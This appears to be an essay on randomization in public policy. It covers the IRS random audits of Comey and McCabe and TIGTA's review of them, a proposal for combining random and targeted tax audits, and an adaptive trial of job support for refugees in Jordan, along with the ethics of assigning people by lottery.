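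These figures still exaggerate the coincidence, because they are for two particular men in two particular years. Reporters would have been just as suspicious if the IRS had picked two other enemies of Trump. *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit*, on the blog Educated Guesswork, points out that Trump disliked a lot of people, so the IRS was reasonably likely to pick some of them. That likelihood depends on how many such people there were and how much they earned. The next table shows the chance that at least two people on a list of Trump's enemies would end up in the reduced samples for 2017 or 2019, if the cuts were random.

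| People on the list | All in the likeliest strata | All in the medium strata |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 42 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 930,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 8,600 |

Assuming a list of 100 enemies, all with unusually high incomes, favors the IRS, but a list of two is too strict because Trump had many more public enemies.

These numbers measure how often an honest draw would produce such a result, not the chance that the draw was honest. To estimate that chance, a reader also has to consider how likely tampering was in the first place. Suppose someone had thought, before hearing of the audits, that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of an official rigging the draw against two of Trump's enemies. If an honest draw would pick two such people 1 time in 220,000, she should now put the chance of rigging at about 96%. If it would do so 1 time in 1,200, she should put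 it at about 11%. The arithmetic was a good reason to investigate, but it could not show whether anyone had cheated.

### Replaying the draw

Mazur told Curry that the IRS had designed the selection so that outsiders such as TIGTA could replicate it, and he expected an investigation to settle the matter.

In July 2022, the IRS had a contractor who was not involved in the original draws rerun them with the original seeds and programs. The rerun selected the same returns for every week it covered. TIGTA compared the lists itself and found the same match. A name added to the weekly lists by hand would have shown up as a mismatch.

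A replay would not expose a name written into the program, because the program would select that person again. So the contractor read the code of the main selection program line by line and found no taxpayer's details in it, and TIGTA searched the programs for the taxpayer numbers from 20 returns. The contractor also ran the 2017 draw with a different seed and got a different mix of people, as expected if the selection was random. TIGTA also checked that the programs had put 20 returns in the right strata and had correctly compared the random numbers with the rate for one stratum in one week of each year.

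TIGTA concluded that the original draws were random, but its evidence had some gaps. The replay covered selections up to April 2018 and July 2020, but the IRS kept selecting returns until March 2019 and May 2021, so the replay would have missed a return filed in October on an extension. The IRS had not kept the original file of random numbers. TIGTA also did not test about 770 returns, filed on a new form for older people, that the IRS had selected outside the usual programs. Federal Times notes that TIGTA named neither Comey nor McCabe, so the public can't tell whether the replay covered their returns.

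The contractor also found a fault that had gone unnoticed since 2010. The program was meant to work through the file of random numbers without using any of them twice, but for most returns it jumped back to an earlier place in the file and reused some numbers. Suppose the tenth number is very low, and the program goes back to the start of the file for a second batch of returns. The tenth return in each batch then gets the same low number, and the IRS may audit both. Nobody chose either person, and each person's chance of being audited is unchanged, but their results are no longer independent. The IRS also ends up auditing some people it would not have picked if the program had worked as planned.

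These selections were both random and mistaken. The replay matched them exactly because it ran the same faulty program, so auditors need to compare the program with the written plan as well as with its earlier output.

### Seeds chosen after the list was known

The replay also could not show whether the IRS had cut the samples honestly. Researchers had fixed the seed for the original draws before the filing season. Nobody could know then which week a person would file or where in that week's order the return would fall, so trying different seeds would not have helped anyone target Comey. But when the IRS cut the samples, its researchers already had the lists of selected returns. They used new seeds to decide which returns to keep, and did not record those seeds before starting.

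This would have made it easy to cheat by trying one seed after another. A random cut from 10,954 returns to 4,000 keeps any given return about 37% of the time, so an official who wanted to keep McCabe's would have needed about three attempts on average. TIGTA watched a researcher rerun the cuts and confirmed that the seeds the office supplied produced the reduced samples. However, this check could not show why the office used those seeds.

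TIGTA found no misconduct, but said there was a risk that the seeds "could have ensured that specific taxpayers" stayed in the sample. It redacted part of its findings on this point in the published report. IRS researchers accepted that they could choose seeds more openly, for instance in front of outside observers.

The timing doesn't rule out cheating either, because IRS executives ordered the cuts in May 2019, November 2019 and December 2020, all while Trump was president. Hot Air noted that McCabe's audit began nine months after Trump left office, and doubted that Rettig would have continued a vendetta for him by then. Rettig told TIGTA that he had not influenced any selection or discussed the programme with either administration, and the deputy commissioner and research officials supported his account. The research office had stopped reporting to the commissioner's office in November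 2017, partly to avoid any appearance of political influence.

Still, rigged cuts would explain little of the coincidence, because a dishonest seed could keep Comey and McCabe in the reduced samples only if the original draws had already picked them. The chance that both men would end up in the reduced samples was 1 in 220,000 if the cuts were honest and at most 1 in 28,000, the chance from the original draws, if both cuts were rigged. The two audits are therefore at most about eight times as likely with rigged cuts, which is weak evidence against officials whom nobody has otherwise caught cheating. Eric Toder, another former head of the IRS research office, said in The Hill's *Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits* that nobody could definitively rule out tampering when the IRS cut the sample, but that he was "99.99 percent sure" there was none.

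### What happened afterwards

News outlets interpreted the findings differently. The Washington Post's headline was "Trump Did Not Target ex-FBI Leaders With Tax Audits", while The New York Times's ended "but Leaves Questions" (headlines collected by TaxProf Blog, 2022). The Times's headline was closer to the evidence. Neal, who in July had been sure of political targeting, said the findings alleviated "some concerns". In its reply, the IRS emphasised that TIGTA had found no misconduct and described a rigged seed as only "theoretically possible".

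The investigation gave the public better reason to trust the original draws, but the IRS could have avoided much of the remaining doubt by writing down a few numbers in advance. Olson had described a larger problem to Curry in July. She said that the likelihood of targeting mattered less than the fact that taxpayers and members of Congress could imagine it, and that "the impact of the lack of trust is huge."

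TIGTA made no recommendations, but said it was looking further into how officials had chosen the seeds. It does not appear to have published the result.

In the 2025 fiscal year, the IRS's enforcement and collection staff fell by 27% and its revenue from audits by 35%, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). The IRS had to cut its 2017 and 2019 samples because managers had not foreseen a shortage of auditors, so fewer staff could mean more late cuts. It is unclear whether the IRS has changed the random audits themselves.

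However, the agency has held back the main public product of its compliance research. It was due to publish a new estimate of the tax gap in autumn 2025 but had not done so by September 2026 (Bell, 2026, *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*). *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the estimate was still missing in mid-November. Random audits can still help the IRS decide whom else to audit, but putting an honest taxpayer through one is harder to justify if the public never sees what the agency learned.

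## A proposal to combine random and targeted tax audits

The IRS fully audits some taxpayers, such as James Comey, mainly to learn about other taxpayers. Its ordinary audits bring in money but reveal little about taxpayers in general. Researchers at Stanford University, two other universities and the IRS have proposed a single procedure for both purposes, called Adaptive Bin Sampling (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). It audits the returns that look worst, picks others by a weighted draw, and uses the known odds of that draw to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall.

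### Why the IRS takes two samples

The IRS aims its ordinary audits at suspicious returns, using a formula that scores each return for the likelihood of a large correction. Averaging the results of these audits would make underpayment look far worse than it is. When Henderson and colleagues wrote, the IRS used only its random audits to estimate the tax gap and train the formula.

The random audits burden many people who have done nothing wrong. From 2006 to 2014, the IRS audited roughly 13,000 to 16,000 returns a year at random, and about half of each year's audits led to no significant change in the tax owed. Over the nine years, about 67,000 taxpayers went through a full audit that found little or nothing. Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that such audits can seem unfair and make people less willing to comply later. Poorly targeted audits also burden compliant taxpayers,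 who face delayed refunds and financial strain, according to the American Bar Foundation's *Modernizing Tax Administration with Predictive Algorithms*.

### How Adaptive Bin Sampling picks returns

Each year, the procedure runs like this:

1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The agency audits the returns with the highest predictions, up to a fixed share of its budget. Chance plays no part in this step.
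3. A formula transforms the remaining predictions into scores. The order stays the same, but the gaps between returns can grow or shrink.
4. The procedure groups returns with similar scores into bins.
5. It draws a bin at random, giving bins with higher average scores a higher chance.
6. It draws one return from that bin, with equal chances for all, and repeats steps 5 and 6 until it has used up the budget.

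One version of the transformation in step 3 is

score = e^(α × prediction)

with the predictions scaled to run from 0 to 1. The number α is a dial between revenue and precision. Suppose an agency has 1,000 returns and can audit 100. It takes the top 80, which leaves 20 audits for the other 920 returns. If these fall into three bins, and every return in a bin has the same prediction, their chances are:

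| Bin | Returns | Prediction | Chance of audit, α = 1 | Chance of audit, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| Middle | 240 | 0.4 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| High | 80 | 0.7 | 10.9% | 19.6% |

Each return's chance of being audited is the number of draws times its bin's probability, divided by the number of returns in the bin. Raising α from 1 to 5 sends about 16 of the 20 draws to the high bin instead of 9, which should bring in more money. But the agency can then expect less than one audit among the 600 returns in the low bin, so it will learn very little about them. A second control sets a minimum probability for every bin, so the agency never ignores one completely.

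### Working back to the whole population

The audited returns are deliberately unrepresentative, so the agency has to correct for that. Henderson and colleagues use a method that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, which works on the same principle as the weighting that Eva's designers used to evaluate their border tests. It divides each audit result by the return's selection probability:

estimated average = (1/N) × sum of (r / p) over the audited returns

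Here N is the number of returns in the population, r is the unpaid tax that an audit of a return finds, and p is the chance that the procedure selects that return.

Suppose that 90 of 100 taxpayers owe $100 each and the other 10 owe $5,000 each. The true average is $590. The agency audits 9 from the first group and 5 from the second. A plain average of the 14 results is $1,850, more than three times too high. But each person in the first group had a 10% chance of selection, so each of those audits counts ten times, and each audit in the second group counts twice:

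(9 × $100 / 0.1 + 5 × $5,000 / 0.5) / 100 = ($9,000 + $50,000) / 100 = $590

The answer is exactly right only because everyone within a group owes the same amount. Suppose instead that one of the 90 owes $5,000, which raises the true average to $639. The agency has a nine in ten chance of missing that person and estimating $590. Otherwise, it audits her, counts her as ten people, and estimates $1,080. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true $639 over many draws. If the agency audited only one of the 90, it would estimate $590 in 89 draws out of 90 and $5,000 in the other. That method would also be unbiased, but its estimate would be much less useful in any single year.

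The method is unbiased because a return with selection probability p is included in the sum with probability p and contributes r/p when included, which averages to r. This holds even if the model's predictions are terrible, as long as the agency knows every selection probability and none is zero. The returns it takes from the top have a probability of 1, so each counts once.

Many bandit algorithms can't meet that condition. Henderson and colleagues tried to calculate people's selection probabilities under a version of Thompson sampling, using census data and 1,000 simulated draws for each round. About 75% came out as zero. Adaptive Bin Sampling avoids the problem by setting each bin's selection probability before the draw and not changing it during the draw.

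*Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation*, a follow-up paper by Chugg, Henderson and colleagues, replaces the bins with a formula that gives each return its own probability of audit, and reports a better trade-off between revenue and precision with almost no bias. It also shows that the two aims conflict less than they seem to, because moderate targeting can improve an estimate. If each return's chance of audit were exactly proportional to its unreported tax, the weighted estimate would have no error. Precision suffers when the agency targets so heavily that it almost never audits returns it thinks are safe.

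### The test on past audits

Henderson and colleagues tested the methods on returns from the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they already knew what each audit had found. For each year, an algorithm chose 600 of about 11,000 returns. Results arrived after a year's delay, so the choices for the first two years were random. They repeated the test 20 times on different subsets of the data.

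In the table, bias is how far the average estimate was from the truth, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates. An audit that finds less than $200 counts as finding nothing. Epsilon-greedy made 10% of its choices at random.

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Always the best-looking returns | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
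| Optimistic, small margin | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Optimistic, large margin | $40.7 million | 15.6% | 10.2% | 40.7% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from its random part | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, for precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

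Random selection found far less money than the other methods, whose revenues were too close to rank with confidence. Always choosing the returns predicted to yield the most did at least as well as exploring, probably because the returns varied so much that the algorithm learned about many kinds anyway. But this method's estimate of total underpayment was off by 16.4%, which would be about $72 billion of the $441 billion tax gap that the IRS was then reporting.

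Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied widely. Counting both bias and spread, its more precise version was typically off by 26.8%, compared with 10.5% for epsilon-greedy with a model-based estimate and 21.5% for always auditing the returns that looked most promising. In a single year, the biased methods would usually have been closer to the true value.

Henderson and colleagues still think that estimates without a guarantee against bias are unacceptable for many public purposes, and federal guidance from 2018 asked agencies for "statistically valid" estimates. There is also a practical reason to guard against bias. Noise shrinks as the sample grows. With 4,000 audits instead of 600, a spread of 24.5% would fall to about 9.5%, other things being equal. Bias might not shrink, and the agency couldn't measure it without some random audits.

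The most relevant comparison for the proposal is with epsilon-greedy when the estimate uses only its random part, because that is roughly what the IRS already does with its two samples. Adaptive Bin Sampling found about as much money, and the spread of its estimates was 17% smaller. It could also make the spread about 35% smaller, but then it found $0.8 million less over the nine years. Merging the samples therefore helps, but much less than it appears to when compared with purely random audits.

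The same goes for the burden on compliant taxpayers. Purely random selection produced 319 fruitless audits in every 600, while Adaptive Bin Sampling and epsilon-greedy each produced about 230. Merging random and targeted audits would spare more people if the IRS wanted a precise estimate. To match the spread of the more precise version with a separate random sample, the IRS would have to choose 20% to 40% of its audits at random. By a rough calculation from the table, that would add about 10 to 30 fruitless audits in every 600.

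The test also left out a serious practical problem because it used only full research audits. If a merged procedure used the IRS's usual narrower audits, it would miss unpaid tax on the parts of the return they didn't examine, and no weighting could correct for that. If it used full audits, each would take longer and the IRS could do fewer of them.

### Who would face the audits

The methods that found more money tended to pick people with higher incomes. Henderson and colleagues compared a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, with a simpler model loosely based on the IRS's existing formula. When each model always selected the returns it ranked highest, the random forest picked people whose average income was roughly $200,000 to $1 million a year higher. It selected more people with incomes above $1 million, but also more people with incomes below $200,000 whose businesses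 or farms took in more than $200,000. So some of the extra burden would fall on small-business owners who are not rich.

Optimistic methods selected people with higher incomes for audit but didn't find more money. These methods favour returns whose results are hard to predict, and the model's errors were larger for the rich. Some of that uncertainty may come from a shortage of data, which more audits could fix, but some may be variation that more audits wouldn't reduce. An algorithm that can't distinguish between the two may keep selecting rich people in order to improve its predictions, even when the audits improve them very little.

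Henderson and colleagues take no position on what distribution of audits would be fair. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that IRS audits still fall overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

### Using random audits to find bias

Random audits can also show whether the targeting is fair, because they include returns that the IRS would otherwise have passed over. Elzayn and colleagues used them for this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), which the tax procedure blog Procedurally Taxing summarises in detail. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, and that differences in income and family structure did not explain the gap.

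Much of the disparity involved the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims for it but received 43% of the audits, according to Fortune (2024). Using the random audits of people who claimed the credit, Elzayn and colleagues tested four ways to choose whom to audit:

| Rule for choosing returns | Audit rate for Black taxpayers, compared with others |
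|---|---|
| Largest true underpayment | Lower |
| Largest predicted underpayment | Lower |
| Most likely to contain any underpayment | Higher |
| Largest predicted overclaim of tax credits | Higher |

The first rule is only a benchmark, since the IRS can't know the true amounts in advance. The second found twice as much underpayment as the existing system, so in this simulation the IRS did not have to choose between revenue and a smaller disparity. The difference came from what the designers built the model to detect, and that choice can produce discrimination even if nobody intends it. However, the results leave out some practical constraints. For example, the IRS can check a tax credit cheaply by post but needs trained staff to check business income.

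Daniel Werfel, then head of the IRS, said the agency had sharply reduced these audits and changed how it selected them. The people audited at random had helped expose a fault in how the IRS treated others, which justifies their trouble better than a national statistic alone.

A merged procedure could support the same kind of test, because every return would keep a known chance of selection. But the test needs enough audits of people the model scores as low-risk, and raising α would remove those audits.

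### Explaining one procedure instead of two

With two samples, the IRS can tell each person either that she was chosen at random and isn't suspected of anything, or that something about her return looked wrong. Merging the samples makes the reason less clear. In the example with three bins, someone in the high bin faces an audit partly because of her score and partly because of the draw, so it would be misleading to call the audit random or to attribute it to her score alone.

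A true explanation could still be short: "Our model put your return in a group of 80, from which we expected to audit about 16, and a computer drew yours." But disclosing exact odds would help people who want to cheat, because a taxpayer who learned that she was in the low bin could underpay with little fear of an audit. Henderson and colleagues note that the IRS has withheld details of its selection methods partly for this reason, and that deterrence needs some unpredictability.

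A procedure that combines random and targeted audits would be harder to check than to explain. For the audits of Comey and McCabe, TIGTA could rerun the original draws using the seeds and simple facts about each return. With Adaptive Bin Sampling, the odds also depend on a model that uses 500 items from the return. With α at 5, moving an enemy's return from the low bin to the high one would raise the chance of an audit about 150-fold. Rerunning the draw with the altered score would give the same result, so it would not expose the change. A reviewer would need the saved model, its training data and the bin boundaries as well as the seed.

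The IRS could get some of the benefit of merging random and targeted audits by training its model on both kinds while keeping two separate draws, each with its own explanation. Henderson and colleagues found that training only on random audits, rather than on both kinds, cost between $1.3 million and $6.2 million over the nine years. Keeping the draws separate would give up some precision, but the agency could still truthfully tell people in the random sample that they were under no suspicion. Because the gains from merging were modest, this looks like the better choice, at least until a larger test shows otherwise.

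### What the IRS has adopted

Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was using this and related research to improve its audit selection but would not directly use any model from the paper. There is no public sign that the IRS has since adopted Adaptive Bin Sampling.

It has, however, brought machine learning into the random audits themselves. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the IRS has piloted AI models for choosing these returns. For the 2019 tax year, it took 4,000 returns in the traditional way and another 4,000 with the help of AI. It then dropped the traditional method. The new approach has two parts:

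- For the first sample, of 1,500 returns, the IRS groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of underpayment, then draws at random within each group. Everyone has some chance of selection.
- For the second, of 2,500 returns, it picks from the rest those more likely to lead to a large tax change. It skipped this sample for 2020 because of a pandemic backlog and brought it back for 2021.

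This resembles Adaptive Bin Sampling in mixing model scores, random draws and high-risk picks, but the IRS has applied it only to research audits and has not merged them with enforcement. The IRS also now selects most people in the programme more for their risk than by chance, although the public knows the programme for random audits. It would mislead those 2,500 people if it told them, as it told Comey in a letter, that it had picked them at random.

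GAO found that the new samples also contain fewer than 500 Earned Income Tax Credit claims a year, down from more than 2,500. Other things being equal, this makes the margins of error for estimates about this group at least 2.2 times as wide. Elzayn and colleagues tested their selection rules on the same group. The IRS is looking for ways to fill such gaps with data from ordinary audits.

GAO also found that no set of IRS documents was complete enough for an analyst to run the models, so an outsider could hardly have checked them. By August 2025, the IRS had fixed most of these problems, but GAO reported that work on a process for validating the models was on hold and that the plan for evaluating the new samples was still incomplete. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) similarly suggested that the agency could make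 more use of past audit results in its AI models for targeted audits.

The IRS may be testing more than the public knows. GAO (2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the agency in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt from public reporting as research. Outsiders also can't yet judge the new samples by their results, because the latest tax gap figure, for 2022, still relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

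## An adaptive trial of job support for refugees in Jordan

People may gain from a draw that decides which kind of help they get, unlike taxpayers in a random audit. In 2019, the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, ran a trial of job support in Jordan. An algorithm kept changing the odds of getting each kind of help, so that later participants would be more likely to get whatever had worked for similar people before them. *An adaptive targeted field experiment* (Caria, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and results.

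Between February and November 2019, the IRC enrolled 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians in three cities. All were aged 18 to 45 and willing to take low-skilled formal work at about the minimum wage. Three in five were women, and only 2% had a wage job. The trial had four arms:

- **Cash:** 65 Jordanian dinars (about $92), enough to cover a typical refugee's job-search costs for about ten weeks. Staff suggested spending it on looking for work, but people could spend it as they liked.
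- **Information:** videos, paper guides and a talk with an employment officer about job interviews and workers' legal rights.
- **Nudge:** a four-week calendar for planning a job search, with a demonstration and text-message reminders.
- **Control:** 4 dinars (about $5.60) and a basic flyer on job interviews, which everyone in the other groups also got.

### The tempered Thompson algorithm

Plain Thompson sampling, in which each option's chance matches the probability that it is best, is good for participants but can be bad for research, because an option that does poorly at first may almost disappear from the trial before anyone has a precise estimate of its effect. The tempered version mixes Thompson sampling with a fixed share of equal random assignment:

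chance of an option = (1 − γ) × p + γ / k

Here p is the probability that the option is best for that type of person, k is the number of options, and γ is the share of people whom the algorithm assigns with equal chances. If γ is 1, this is an ordinary randomized trial, and if γ is 0, it is plain Thompson sampling. With four options and a γ of 20%, the chances might look like this:

| Option | Probability that it is best | Chance of getting it |
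|---|---|---|
| Cash | 70% | 61% |
| Information | 20% | 21% |
| Nudge | 10% | 13% |
| Control | 0% | 5% |

The Jordan trial used these settings, so after the opening weeks nobody's chance of getting any option could fall below 5% or rise above 85%. (An appendix to the paper uses γ for the 5% floor itself, which is why the figure 0.05 also appears there.)

The floor limits how imprecise the results can get. If one option had taken 85% of the places, the standard error for each of the others would have been about 1.6 percentage points, roughly twice what it would have been under equal assignment. Caria and colleagues suggest a larger γ when the results will guide help for many people outside the trial and a smaller one when the participants are especially vulnerable, and both conditions arguably held in Jordan.

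The algorithm set the chances separately for 16 types of people, defined by nationality, gender, whether they had finished high school and whether they had ever had a wage job. Some types included few people, so the algorithm moved its estimate of how well an option worked for each type towards that option's results among the other types, much as Eva did with small groups of travellers. It made a smaller adjustment when an option's success varied more between types.

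The algorithm learned from a short phone call six weeks after each person enrolled, which covered only whether they had a wage job. For the first six weeks there were no answers to use, so everyone had a 25% chance of each option.

### How the odds shifted

The odds of being assigned to each option changed less than the designers had hoped. The algorithm at first favoured the nudge, then slowly reversed this after the 20th week, and in the last week the overall shares were still close to equal. The clearest shift was among Syrian women who had not finished high school and had never had a wage job. By the last week, the algorithm was assigning almost 60% of them to cash, which means it had calculated a probability of a little under 70% that cash was best for them. Even at the end of the trial, the estimated ranges for these women's six-week employment rate overlapped, at 1% to 5% with cash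 and 0% to 3% without help.

The odds changed so little because no kind of help clearly raised employment at six weeks. The later surveys gave different results for Syrians. The table shows effects in percentage points compared with the control group. The number in brackets is the p-value, the probability of a gain at least that large if the help made no difference to anyone.

| Syrians | Six weeks | Two months | Four months |
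|---|---|---|---|
| Employment in control group | 2.7% | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| Effect of cash | +1.3 (0.123) | +5.2 (0.017) | +3.8 (0.027) |
| Effect of information | −0.4 (0.626) | +4.7 (0.036) | +1.9 (0.148) |
| Effect of nudge | +0.5 (0.348) | +3.5 (0.081) | +0.3 (0.449) |

An extra 3.8 points after four months is a large effect when only 5.2% of the control group had work. But these p-values count only gains, and a test that also allowed for losses would roughly double them. When Caria and colleagues adjusted for testing three kinds of help, the p-values for the effect of cash were 0.051 at two months and 0.081 at four, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. I think this is fairly good evidence that cash helped Syrians find work for a few months. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted, because the pandemic lockdown stopped the six-month survey.

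None of the help had a clear effect on employment among Jordanians. The estimated effects at two and four months were all slightly negative, by amounts that chance could easily explain.

After four months, information had raised refugees' employment by an estimated 1.9 percentage points, more than a third of the control group's rate, but the trial was too small to distinguish this gain from zero. *Job Search Assistance for Syrian Refugees in Jordan*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized evaluations, therefore goes too far in saying that information had no impact.

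### Learning from the wrong answer

A stranger made the six-week call, while the employment officers who had enrolled the participants carried out the later surveys. Caria and colleagues think that many people, particularly Syrians, trusted the officers more and were readier to tell them about informal work. If so, the algorithm was learning from answers in which refugees had reason to hide such work. The later surveys could also have overstated employment, because people who had been given $92 might have wanted to give good news to the officer who enrolled them.

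Adapting the odds did very little for the people in the trial. Caria and colleagues estimate that it raised employment at six weeks by 0.2 percentage points compared with equal assignment (95% range 0 to 0.4), which is seven or eight more people in work out of 3,770.

They then simulated the trial as if the algorithm had learned from the two-month survey instead. Employment would have been 11.2% with no help, 12.4% in an ordinary trial and 13.4% in an adaptive one, so adapting would have nearly doubled the gain. However, they assumed that the effects measured at two months were the true ones, although some of the differences between options were probably due to chance. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that the algorithm can work than that it would have raised employment this much.

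Luck also affects the trial's best-known result, that targeting help by type raises employment by about one percentage point. Even if all four options are equally good, one will look best by chance for each of the 16 types, and adding up the winners' leads will show a gain that does not exist. Caria and colleagues argue that their statistical method needs no correction for this. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, reply that this is true only if the method's underlying model is right, and the model assumes that each type has a single best option. They reanalysed the data by repeatedly choosing the best option for each type from earlier participants' results and testing the choices on later participants. The table shows the estimated gain in employment from giving each type its best option instead of no help,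 in percentage points with 95% ranges.

| Group and time | Original method | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, six weeks | 1.7 (0.1 to 3.3) | 0.3 (−2.0 to 2.5) |
| Everyone, two months | 4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 2.1 (−1.5 to 5.7) |
| Everyone, four months | 2.7 (0.6 to 4.9) | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.5) |
| Syrians, two months | 8.3 (4.1 to 12.6) | 7.1 (1.3 to 13.0) |

The new method tends to give low estimates in samples of this size, so its result does not rule out a gain for everyone. Whitehouse and colleagues see the result for Syrians as support for targeting, but it is the only one of their nine estimates whose range excludes zero. It also compares targeted help with no help. Giving cash to every Syrian would have raised employment by an estimated 5.2 points, and the trial can't show that targeting would do better.

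### When a government may randomize

A randomized pilot may give some people worse help than others, and the usual justification for this is equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which option is better. The idea comes from medicine, where it explains how a doctor can owe each patient the best available care and still let chance choose the treatment. MacKay (2020), in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, adapts it to public policy. He argues that governments owe people certain outcomes, such as basic health care or enough to eat. People therefore have a claim to the best-proven policy that their government could sustain while respecting their rights and meeting its other duties. A government may assign people by chance, on his account, in three kinds of case:

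1. Experts reasonably disagree about whether any of the options, or the policy that people are owed, is better than the others. The evidence does not have to be evenly balanced, as long as some experts have good reasons for favouring one option and some for favouring another.
2. The agency has no power to introduce the policy that people are owed, and experts are unsure whether the new option is better than the existing one. In 2011, the US Department of Agriculture tested a 30-cent bonus for every dollar of food benefits that people spent on fruit and vegetables. MacKay supposes that what recipients were really owed was higher benefits, but only Congress could raise them.
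3. One option is clearly better, but it goes beyond what the government owes anyone, and it is scarce. His example is Ontario's guaranteed-income pilot, which offered a single person up to $16,989 a year when the ordinary benefit was at most $8,472.

MacKay's argument covers trials that governments run, authorize or fund. An aid organisation ran the Jordan trial, but Germany's state development agency paid for the fieldwork, so the argument is at least relevant. However, a government may owe less to people abroad than to its own residents.

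I think the Jordan trial met MacKay's standard of equipoise on employment, though it would clearly fail if equipoise required that nobody involved had a favourite. Around the launch, the researchers asked 20 IRC staff to forecast employment after six weeks. The median forecast from the 16 staff in Amman was 20% for cash, 10% for information, 9% for the nudge and 2.25% for the control group. Four senior staff in New York were less optimistic but also put cash first. But individual forecasts varied widely, earlier research on job-search help had found mixed results, and the local staff turned out to be much too hopeful.

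Equipoise is harder to claim for poverty. Syrian households in the trial spent about 2.4 dinars per person a day, well below the national poverty line of 3.5, and 65 dinars would clearly help them more than 4. In group interviews, cash was by far the most popular kind of help. So whether there was equipoise depends on whether the programme was meant to get people into work or to make them less poor.

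### Whether scarcity is enough

Without equipoise, the natural defence of the Jordan trial is that there was not enough cash for everyone, so a lottery was a fair way to share it. MacKay takes this idea from the political theorist Peter Stone, who argues that a lottery keeps reasons out of a decision. This is useful when there are no good reasons left for choosing between people, for instance because several have equally strong claims to something that only some of them can have. Scarcity alone therefore does not justify a lottery. MacKay thinks it would probably be unjust to allocate scarce vaccines by lot in a pandemic, because some people need them more. Ontario's pilot is easier to defend, since nobody had a prior claim to the extra money.

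In *Public Policy Experiments without Equipoise* (2023), Douglas MacKay and Emma Cohn conclude that randomizing access to a better option can be fair under some conditions. But they reject two designs that researchers often offer as fairer, which are giving everyone the better option eventually, in a random order, and uneven randomization, which puts more people in the better group. Adaptive assignment is a sophisticated form of uneven randomization, so the same objection applies. If people are owed cash, raising the share who get it from 25% to 85% wrongs fewer of them, but the other 15% are still owed it.

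The scarcity defence does not fit the Jordan trial well. The algorithm had no limit on how many people could get cash. If cash had quickly proved best for every type of participant, the IRC would have had to give it to as many as 85% of new participants, which suggests that it was not rationing a fixed budget. Participants' claims were not obviously equal either, since cash most helped refugees who spent less than the median, and the draw took no account of how poor anyone was. The better defence is that nobody knew what would get people into work, and the trial was a reasonable way to find out.

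### Untested policies for everyone

Surveys of attitudes to trials have found that some people would rather give everyone the same policy than assign policies at random, even when both options are acceptable. The standard reply is that imposing an untested policy on everyone is also an experiment, but one without a control group. People face the same uncertainty as in a trial, and nobody finds out whether the policy worked.

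In MacKay's example, experts expect policies A and B each to produce a benefit of 6 units per person. B does, but A produces 8. If the government imposes B on everyone, they are all equal, but nobody is better off than in a trial and half are worse off. The government may also never discover that A was better. In a trial, people are unequal for a while, but they all start with the same prospects, and everyone can have A afterwards.

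This argument also has a democratic version. Voters are supposed to judge governments by results, which they can't do well if nobody can separate a policy's effects from everything else that happened at the time. A government that runs a trial and publishes the results gives its opponents the means to show that it was wrong. I find this persuasive for elected governments, provided that they publish unwelcome results and act on them. It is less persuasive for the Jordan trial, because the refugees had no vote over the IRC, its donors or the Jordanian government.

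The reply works as an argument against imposing an untested policy, but not against imposing a well-proven one, and people will often disagree about which kind a given policy is.

### Early and late participants

Adaptive assignment is meant to reduce the number of people who get the worse options. Suppose 1,000 people join a trial in which one of four options is best. Equal assignment gives that option to 250 of them. An adaptive trial might give the first 200 people equal chances, so that 50 get the best option, then immediately identify that option and give it to 680 of the other 800. In total, 730 people would get it.

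A person who joined early had a 25% chance of getting the best option, while someone with the same needs who joined later had an 85% chance, partly because of what researchers learned from the first person. Adapting the odds helps later participants without making the early one worse off, since she would also have had a 25% chance in an ordinary trial. The difference looks unfair, but keeping the odds fixed to avoid it would again make some people worse off and nobody better off.

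This defence has weak points. Early evidence can be misleading, and if the nudge was in fact worse than cash, people who joined while the algorithm favoured it had worse odds than equal assignment would have given them. Adapting the odds also makes the estimates for the less favoured options less precise, which may hurt people who rely on the results later. And if jobseekers knew that the odds would improve, those who could wait would have a reason to, leaving the most desperate to join first.

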